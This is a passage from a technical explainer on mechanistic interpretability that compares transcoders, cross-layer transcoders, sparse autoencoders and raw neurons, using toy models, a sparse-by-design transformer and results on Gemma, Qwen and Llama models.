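The skip transcoder has a strong direct edge here, while a plain transcoder with the same two directions would have none. The number of paths doubles with every layer in between, so a latent in the first layer of an 18-layer model reaches the last layer by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, paths. Summing over these paths still takes little compute, because a computer multiplies by one layer's matrix at a time. But the edge is hard to explain because it now depends on large matrices that nobody has labelled. A researcher could give each skip path its own node in the graph, but nobody could label those nodes either.

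The skip path also makes the intervention test harder to pass, and therefore more informative. With plain transcoders, a direct edge holds automatically when the MLP layers in between are fixed. An edge through W₂ predicts how the real layer 2 responds, so the researcher has to let that layer respond, and its response may differ from the prediction.

### Circuits that the model does not use

Georg Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that cross-layer transcoders can merge several steps of a computation into one. They built a tiny model with two MLP layers by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and tests whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

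e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c equals d instead, only e is 1 and i is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the model perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned a latent in the second layer that read e, f, g and h, as the real layer does. When trained to be sparse enough, the cross-layer transcoder had no active latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the second layer's output directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show a one-step computation, although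 the model computes the answer in two steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages one latent to write to several layers, rather than separate latents to write to one layer each. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for a latent depends on its activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joined length of only 2, so one latent that writes to four layers is penalized less than four equally active latents that write to one layer each. The penalty also passes through tanh, which never exceeds 1. If the scale is set so that a latent with one decoder vector has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, four such latents have a total penalty of 3.05, while one latent with four decoder vectors has a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96.

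Lange and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active latents per token as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder with a matching setup had about the same number in every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread evenly across layers.

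They also traced how Gemma 2 2B completes the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also responded to such lists in other texts, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such latents and looked like pure memorisation. This is good evidence that the cross-layer transcoder missed something the model can use, but nobody knows the model's true circuit for the licence, and the per-layer graph could contain steps that the model doesn't need.

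Some readers of an early version of the work doubted that faithfulness matters if the outputs are right. One asked Lange and colleagues to show that the cross-layer transcoder fails on inputs outside its training data, such as values other than +1 and −1. Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than giving correct outputs on new inputs, because two different circuits can give the same output on every input.

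A hand-built shortcut for the toy model supports him. Four latents of the form max(0, ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs, reproduce i from the inputs in one step. They are exact whenever a, b, c and d all lie between −1 and +1, which includes the 16 training inputs. The shortcut and the original differ only outside that range. For example, at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0. A test on new inputs could easily miss this difference, but erasing e, f, g and h before the second layer shows that the two work differently, because the original's answer drops to 0 and the shortcut's stays the same.

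Ameisen and colleagues' usual intervention might not expose it, because suppressing one of the lookup latents and holding the outputs of both layers at their altered values lowers i, as the one-step graph predicts. The researcher has to cut the link between the two layers in the original model, as Lange and colleagues did. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this risk. In their per-layer graph for the prompt about capital cities, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. They write that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful if the model really works that way.

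There is no proven remedy yet. Lange and colleagues suggested penalising the length of each decoder vector separately. Another researcher who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported that active latents were spread across the layers much as before. The tanh may be part of the reason. In the example above, adding the four lengths separately only raises the penalty on the latent that writes to four layers from 0.96 to 1.00.

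*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another proposal, Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when its output responds to small input changes differently from the original layer's. In the toy model, the real second layer responds to a change in e but the cross-layer transcoder's version doesn't, so the penalty would discourage the shortcut. Jacobian matching could also help per-layer transcoders, since they too learn only to match a layer's outputs and can do so by a different mechanism.

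## A language model whose true features are known

Scores for probing, interpretability and replacement all judge a dictionary indirectly, because nobody knows which latents it should have learned from an ordinary language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed that SAEs can score almost as well on such measures when some of their weights are held at or near random values during training. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing.

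They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE found only 43% of the directions, and the other three designs found 7% to 9%.

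*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the artificial data more realistic by using 16,384 directions, with correlations between them and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. No SAE design recovered all the directions. The best SAEs detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression.

A transcoder cannot be tested on data of this kind, because no layer computed the data and there is no input to predict it from. *Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, addresses this with a language model whose MLP layers are sparse by design.

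### A model with eight active neurons per layer

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here TopK keeps eight neurons per token. A neuron's row in V_in is its key, the input direction that activates it, and its column in V_out is its value, the vector it writes. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight value vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, and a researcher can identify those eight neurons.

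The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels. When they cut the number of active neurons from 64 to eight, they needed about 2.3 times as many neurons to predict text equally well. The model they chose predicts text about as well as a dense model (one with no limit on active neurons) with 1,024 neurons per layer, but it is eight times as wide. About 3.5% of its neurons are dead.

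By construction, the layer adds only the eight value vectors to the residual stream. The researchers separately checked whether a person can make sense of each neuron, using a detection test on 100 random neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an explanation of each neuron and applied it to 20 new texts.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
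| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the dense neurons are barely describable and the sparse ones mostly are. One layer-2 neuron, for instance, is active where a character in a story learns a lesson. The equal-width model shows that most of the gain comes from sparsity. The test favoured strong activations because it sampled activating texts in proportion to activation strength, and the group's earlier study found this type of score too easy to pass. But the comparison of dictionaries doesn't depend on the score, since the neurons are the layer's real units whether or not they are easy to describe.

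The researchers also looked for small circuits on 16 prompts that the model completes confidently. On 15 of them, a circuit of at most 49 neurons (median 12) kept at least 95% of the next word's original probability when all other neurons were switched off. The model sometimes has other ways to reach the answer. In a story where a girl brushes her hair and looks in the mirror, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but switching off those three left about 90% of the word's probability.

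### Matching latents to neurons

The researchers trained an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder on layer 2, the middle layer (counting from 0). Both had 8,192 latents and k = 8, matching the layer itself, and both used the same training settings.

A dictionary can learn the right vectors in any order, so a researcher has to pair them with the true ones before comparing. *Sparse Transformer* uses mean max cosine similarity, which Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) had applied to artificial data. This measure finds each true vector's highest cosine similarity with any learned vector, then averages these maxima.

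Suppose the true value vectors are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and a dictionary has learned P = (1, 0, 0), Q = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and R = (0.96, 0.28, 0).

| True vector | Cosine with P | Cosine with Q | Cosine with R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 (P) |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 (Q) |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (Q) |

The score is (1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.8, which is fairly high even though the dictionary found only one of the three vectors. Q is a blend of B and C and counts toward the score for both. R is nearly a copy of P, which does not lower the score.

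Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by allowing each latent only one partner. In the example, B must then pair with R, and the score drops to (1 + 0.28 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.69. The difference is probably smaller in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs from different training runs on Pythia-160M and found the nearest-match score only slightly higher than the one-to-one score.

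### The transcoder wins on both measures

The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true value vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other numbers of active latents, with Matryoshka training, and with BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

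| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder does better than the SAE in every row. Its similarity is about 1.5 to 1.75 times the SAE's, but its advantage in error is much smaller with Matryoshka training. The similarities varied by about 0.0002 between seeds, but the seeds changed only the dictionaries, since every run used the same layer of the same language model.

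Both dictionaries did worse with four active latents than with eight, and slightly better with 16. The drop at k = 4 fits *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which found that SAEs learn incorrect features when their L0 (the number of active latents) is wrong, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The small gain at k = 16 is harder to reconcile with that finding, because this model, unlike an ordinary one, has a known correct L0, which is eight.

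The transcoder was better at finding what neurons write than what activates them. Its encoder directions had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true keys at k = 8. This may understate the match, because different keys can respond almost identically if the layer's inputs rarely vary in the directions where the keys differ. The SAE's encoder has no counterpart to the keys, because it reads the layer's output.

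### Why the SAE loses although it sees its target

The SAE has the easier task, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina point out that the model also satisfies the SAE's assumptions exactly. Every output is a positively weighted sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and the SAE has enough latents to represent all of them.

The researchers think this happens because the SAE's training target is too weak a constraint. Many dictionaries can reconstruct a set of output vectors well, including some with directions the model never uses. They argue that the transcoder rules out such dictionaries because it has to reproduce the layer's response to every input.

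The results support only a weaker version of this. The transcoder explained about 99% of the variance, but its vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, so it too predicted well with partly wrong vectors. The cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained on a hand-built model reproduced that model perfectly with a lookup table.

The encoder is another possible explanation, and it makes the SAE's advantage look smaller. An SAE must infer which eight neurons were active from a 256-dimensional sum of their value vectors. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that the usual kind of encoder (a weighted sum for each latent, followed by a simple nonlinearity) cannot do this correctly for every combination, even when a slower, iterative method could.

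For example, suppose three neurons have the value vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the layer activates the first two at strength 1, so its output is (1, 1, 0). An encoder that reads along the true value vectors gets raw values of 1, 1 and 1.2, so with k = 2 it selects the third neuron, which was inactive. Tilting the encoder directions fixes this for three vectors in three dimensions, but it cannot correct all the overlaps at once for 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions.

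The transcoder doesn't have this problem, because it reads the same input as the layer. If its encoder learns the true keys, TopK always selects the right eight neurons. The transcoder can therefore represent the exact solution, whereas the SAE can represent the right decoder but probably has no encoder that works with it.

A poor encoder could also harm the SAE's decoder, since the two train together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives some support for this on artificial data. The paper froze the vectors that SAEs had learned and replaced the encoder with an iterative method, but this still performed worse than a method that had learned its own vectors iteratively, because the SAEs had learned worse vectors. Running the same experiment on the Sparse Transformer would show how much of the SAE's deficit comes from its encoder and how much from its training target.

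### How far the result reaches

The main reason for caution is that the layer under test has the same form as a transcoder. In an ordinary model, the layer is dense and often gated, and no small set of latents reproduces it exactly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that transcoders are usually much wider than the layers they replace and often use different nonlinear units, so they can represent computations that the original layers could not.

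The researchers reply that the transcoder still won with k = 4, k = 16, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, where its selection rule no longer matches the layer's. This shows that the transcoder doesn't need an exact match. But all these variants still read the same input through one direction per latent and write one vector each, so the true keys and values are still natural for them to learn. They all differ less from the layer than a transcoder does from a gated MLP in Gemma.

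The results on ordinary models support this. Plain transcoders were level with SAEs or modestly better on FLUX, and worse on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. None of these differences is close to the 3.8-fold gap in error, so much of that gap probably comes from the match in form.

The study's materials would allow a fairer test. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many are active, to imitate the sparse layer, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron's influence fell mostly on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones, which is how superposition is supposed to work in ordinary models. Researchers could train an SAE and a transcoder on this dense layer and score both against the original sparse neurons. The transcoder would then no longer have the same form as the layer it imitates. However, the dense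 layer is an imperfect copy with a larger error than either dictionary's, so neither could be expected to find all the original neurons.

The study gives no average similarity for a random dictionary as a reference point, but it can be estimated. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625. The largest of 8,192 such values is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, so random vectors would score about 0.24. The SAE's 0.465 is clearly better, but even the transcoder's 0.709 is far from 1 and corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Dead neurons explain little of the shortfall. If 3.5% of the layer's neurons are dead and match only at the random level, leaving them out raises the transcoder's score to about 0.73.

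Very different dictionaries can also have the same average. The transcoder would score about 0.71 if it matched 62% of the neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance, or if it matched every neuron at 0.71. The first dictionary would be useful for most neurons, while the second might contain no latent that a researcher could trust. Counting the neurons matched above some cutoff would separate the two cases, and Korznikov and colleagues reported such a count in their artificial test.

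Weighting neurons by how often they are active would also help. In the artificial data, SAEs found almost only the most frequent directions. The Sparse Transformer's neurons also vary widely in frequency. Among those the researchers describe, one is active on 0.45% of tokens and another on 0.01%. Since the transcoder leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, it has probably learned the common neurons better than the rare ones.

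The study doesn't include a skip transcoder, the version that Paulo and colleagues recommended. Including one would have been a useful test, because the correct skip matrix for this layer is known to be zero. A skip transcoder that learned a large W_skip here would be using its linear path to reproduce something the neurons compute, and its latents might match the true values less well even if its error went down.

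The main result also comes from one layer of one very small model. The researchers chose layer 2 because earlier work suggests that middle layers hold richer concepts than early or late ones, and they acknowledge that a model trained on children's stories has neurons mainly for surface patterns, characters' states and simple plot conventions. They steered the model with a real neuron that tracks hunger, and setting it to −5 times its activation sharply reduced the probability of "eat", but they did not steer with the latents of either dictionary. Clamping the nearest latent from each dictionary and comparing the effects would show whether higher similarity leads to better steering.

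## How many transcoder latents are the model's own neurons

In the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues could compare a transcoder's latents with the neurons that computed the layer's output. A transcoder may also copy some of the neurons in an ordinary model, where the layer isn't sparse. Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed this when they built attribution graphs for the same model from both transcoders and thresholded neurons. Many latents matched a neuron with similar effects on the output, similar activating texts and similar links to the rest of the graph. They call such a latent a neuron feature. If neuron features account for most of what a transcoder computes, a researcher could get much of its benefit from the neurons themselves.

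### A single reading direction for a gated neuron

A transcoder latent reads its input along one encoder direction, while a gated neuron reads along two, w_gate and w_up. Its activation a is

g = w_gate · x, u = w_up · x, a = σ(g) · u

Here σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. A strong activation therefore usually needs a large positive g, and a is then close to g·u. A small change in x changes the activation at a rate of

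slope of a ≈ u · w_gate + g · w_up

If g and u are both 3, the activation is 9 and the slope points along w_up + w_gate. If g is 3 and u is −3, the activation is −9 and the slope points along w_up − w_gate. So a thresholded neuron has a separate reading direction for each sign.

The approximation is worse when g and u differ in size. At g = 5 and u = 1, the slope has a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with w_up + w_gate, if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. In 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at strong activations roughly matched the prediction. The two reading directions are the sum and difference of w_up and w_gate, so they are perpendicular only when w_up and w_gate have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the reading directions are nearly perpendicular because w_up and w_gate are, which isn't quite the right reason.

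### Counting neuron features

A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's reading and writing directions, respectively. Such a match would almost never occur by chance. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 20,480 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. But a neuron feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can still differ noticeably from its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose this threshold because most transcoders have a distinct cluster of latents with high similarity for both the encoder and the decoder, though the cluster's edge can fall anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

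They counted neuron features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows how much the result depends on the threshold and the layers for the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which all have 262,144 latents.

| Model | Share of latents (0.6, one layer) | Share of activations (0.6, one layer) | Share of latents (0.7, second half of layers) | Share of activations (0.7, second half of layers) |
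|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

The single layer is two-thirds of the way through each model. Shabalin and Piotrowski claim that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers, which fits the 0.6 columns well. With the stricter threshold and an average over the second half of the layers, the claim holds for seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, for Qwen 3 1.7B.

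Neuron features can be a small part of the dictionary and still produce most of the activations because they are active far more often than other latents. In the 4B model's single layer, the average neuron feature is active about 18 times as often as the average other latent. Neuron features make up more of the dictionary in larger models, mainly because those models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. But the 27B model's transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed neurons, so there must be several near-copies of many neurons.

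A neuron feature is also more selective than its neuron. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as the neuron it matches. Across 238 pairs, the neuron's activation was usually a good predictor of whether the latent was active (median AUC 0.977). It was a poor predictor for most pairs with encoder similarity below 0.7, even though their decoders matched closely, so the criterion needs both encoder and decoder similarity.

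Early layers have fewer neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons there respond to more unrelated things, which makes them less useful to copy. The same pattern appears in attribution graphs. For every transcoder tested, neuron features make up at most 33% of the latents in the graphs in the first third of the layers. In the last third, they make up at least 40%, except for the Llama 3.2 1B transcoder, where they make up about 38%.

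A neuron without a matching latent may still be important, because copying neurons is hard even for a network of the same shape. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLP layers to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. A layer of the original width recovered 72.6% of the neurons at the 0.7 threshold, and one with a quarter of the width recovered 6.3%. The narrower layer imitated another 7% of the neurons by combining several of its own, though none of its neurons had closely matching weights. Counting matches may therefore understate how much of a neuron's behaviour a transcoder reproduces.

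### The layer's response to small changes

Near any given input, an MLP layer acts like a linear map J(x), as the discussion of attribution through an MLP layer explained. A transcoder has a local map too, which adds up one term for each active latent:

J_transcoder(x) = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of a change along the encoder direction e and writes it along the decoder direction d. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two maps by treating each matrix as a long list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they obtained the following results with a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder:

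| Latents included | Similarity to the layer's local map |
|---|---|
| All active latents | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other latents | about 0.05 |

Late layers of the 12B and 27B models gave similar results. The other latents reached only about 0.1 in those layers, except in the last few. Thresholded neurons did better than the full transcoder by 0.1 to 0.2.

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs well and still respond wrongly to small changes in its input. The skip transcoder in the earlier example matched y = t² exactly at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its slope at t = 1 was 3 instead of 2. Part of the low similarity is also unavoidable, because a few dozen latents cannot match a map of much higher rank. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best similarity any map of the same rank could reach, and the thresholded neurons came fairly close to it.

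This is good evidence that latents other than neuron features do not describe how the layer responds to a small change in its input. It doesn't show how well they predict the effect of a large intervention, such as removing a concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test only on JumpReLU transcoders and acknowledge that they did not test faithfulness under interventions.

They also found that in two cross-layer transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron's reading direction, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models. This fits Lange and colleagues' argument that cross-layer transcoders learn shortcuts, but latents that combine several neurons across layers would produce the same pattern.

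### Which latents come back after retraining

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, a second transcoder trained from different random weights should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders (k = 64) at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

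| Latents in the transcoder | Stable latents | Stable latents that are neuron features | Other stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 11,500 |

The million-latent transcoder has only about 22,000 stable latents, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening a transcoder is unlikely to uncover many new stable latents, and that most stable ones are neuron features.

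The similar totals are somewhat misleading, because fewer than half of the stable latents in the million-latent transcoder are neuron features. Between the narrowest and the widest transcoder, the number of stable latents that don't match a neuron rises fivefold, while the number of stable neuron features levels off and then falls. Widening the transcoder therefore uncovers stable latents beyond the neurons, but very few relative to the added width.

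The sparsity method matters even more. At 262,000 latents, the two JumpReLU transcoders had about 67,000 stable latents, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. More than 80% of the latents that both runs found therefore did not match any individual neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they can't explain these latents. The result limits their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer, especially because the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also use JumpReLU.

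A latent's initial values also influence its final ones. After training, the encoders of TopK transcoder latents that were not neuron features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random initial values, while those of neuron features had roughly zero similarity. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents had moved far from their initial values, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then started each encoder at a neuron's reading direction with a little noise added. After training, 92% of the encoders still had similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. At k = 32, FVU rose only from 0.195 to 0.209 and KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Since two quite different sets of encoders reproduce the layer about equally well, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular latent is part of the model.

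### Why neurons can win on KL and lose on FVU

Thresholded neurons with one trained linear map beat transcoders on KL divergence but had a higher FVU, as the background section described. The map takes the output of the pruned layer, y, and corrects it:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

Shabalin and Piotrowski initialize W_recon to the identity matrix and train it for 10,000 steps on a mixture of FVU and KL. The neurons also had a lower KL than the transcoders on the other models they tested. Across models, they report that the transcoders' FVU fell between that of neurons with only the linear map and that of neurons with both the linear map and a skip path, although on Gemma 3 4B the extra terms closed only part of the gap.

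FVU and KL can disagree because FVU also counts errors in output that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer writes along two directions with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A replacement that reproduces the first direction exactly and always outputs the mean for the second has an FVU of 0.1, but it loses everything later layers use. Another that reproduces the second direction exactly and explains half of the variance along the first has an FVU of 0.45 and a KL of zero.

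Shabalin and Piotrowski may be right that part of what transcoders learn doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. But their comparison favours the neurons, because they trained the neurons' linear map partly on KL and used existing transcoders without that training. Fine-tuning the transcoders with the same mixture of losses would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the neurons themselves. Averaging over web text could also hide rare latents that matter a great deal for a few predictions.

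Low KL matters more if a replacement model is supposed to predict the same tokens, while FVU matters more if a researcher wants to know everything an MLP layer writes, including what later layers ignore on ordinary text.

### Addition and line breaks

Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a transcoder with 131,072 latents at the same layer and selected the 87 that wrote most strongly to the same part of the output. In what they write, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well. The researchers subtracted each group's contributions from the real layer's output and measured how often the model still added correctly.

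| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | no noticeable drop |

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, removing the 24 in addition to the 63 lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so the 24 must contribute something, perhaps the same information in a redundant form. This counts against their view that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training, which they hold because removing the 24 alone had no effect.

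The evidence on line breaks is also mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active at particular positions within a line of text, which helps the model predict where the line ends. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight cleanest latents of this kind each followed the activation pattern of a single neuron. Across all layers, however, only 27 of the 142 latents that passed a looser test for being active around one position were neuron features.

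### What the other latents add

The main weakness of neurons is that their weaker activations are harder to interpret than those of transcoder latents, as the background section described. The probing results also showed that transcoders have latents for particular word pairs that no single neuron represents.

A prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red" illustrates the difference. Gemma 3 4B's answer depends on several neurons in layer 22. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "display" and "redirect". Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general, and neuron 10102 to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". One of them writes approximately

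0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

This mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The latent seems to combine a neuron whose meanings include "red" with a neuron for colours, which gives a cleaner concept than either. But the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the same layer had only neuron features on this prompt, and one of them mixed "red" and "transparent" just as its neuron does, so whether a transcoder separates the concepts depends on its training.

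Latents outside the neuron-feature cluster are often related to neurons too. On average, when a latent in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder was active, its most similar neuron was among the 128 strongest on that token 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Only a small share of the transcoder's latents are neuron features, so many of the rest probably pick out part of what a single neuron does.

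Shabalin and Piotrowski used this idea to build a transcoder in which each signed neuron has 16 latents that can be active only when the neuron is among the strongest. Compared with an ordinary transcoder at k = 32, FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.221 and KL fell from 1.29 to 1.15. A language model could distinguish the groups of activations within a neuron about as well with this design (92%) as with the ordinary transcoder (94%). The design ties every latent to a known part of the model with little loss in performance.

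Neurons also give less complete attribution graphs than some transcoders when only a few units are active. On 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than thresholded neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token. Ordinary TopK transcoders didn't have this advantage. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1 by definition, but makes the graph too large to read.

### Autoencoders on the MLP output

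An SAE on the MLP output can copy neurons too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two such SAEs at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with k = 64 and 262,144 latents, again changing only the seed. Because an SAE reconstructs its own input, they compared both its encoder and its decoder with each neuron's output direction, and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

About 4.4% of the SAE's latents were neuron features, and they produced 19.2% of the activations. In the transcoder of the same width and k, 5.4% of the latents were neuron features at the stricter threshold of 0.7, and they produced 19.6% of the activations. In the second run, 83% of the SAE's neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of its other latents. Overall, 4.8% of the SAE's latents and 7.8% of the transcoder's recurred.

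These results suggest that SAEs copy neurons somewhat less often than transcoders do, and that their other latents are even less stable. But the results come from one layer and two runs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe them inconsistently. They list MLP-output SAEs among the dictionaries that showed the same pattern, but say in their limitations that they did not study the connection between these SAEs and neurons. They also suggest there that MLP-output SAEs may be more promising for attribution graphs because they learn fewer neuron features at a lower cost.

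### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues had already shown that researchers can trace circuits through neurons without training a dictionary. Besides the circuit for matching verbs to subjects, they examined prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, which require the model to work out the state first. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

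*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes Arora and colleagues' verb circuits only as comparable to SAE circuits in sparsity and faithfulness. The comparison was with SAEs, so it doesn't show whether transcoders would give smaller circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski's replacement scores provide part of the missing comparison, and they favour the best transcoders at low L0.

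Shabalin and Piotrowski also used a neuron graph to change the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced this behaviour to 41 neurons in layers 30 to 45 and multiplied their outputs by −4. The share of conversations that a judge rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness stayed the same. They did not compare this with transcoder latents, and they note that removing a single direction from the model's activations would work at least as well.

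### Do most neurons have one main job?

Cammarata makes a much stronger claim about neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He argues that a network's own neurons are the right units to study and that researchers don't need a second model to untangle them. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, earlier helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

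In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also use poles as their unit.

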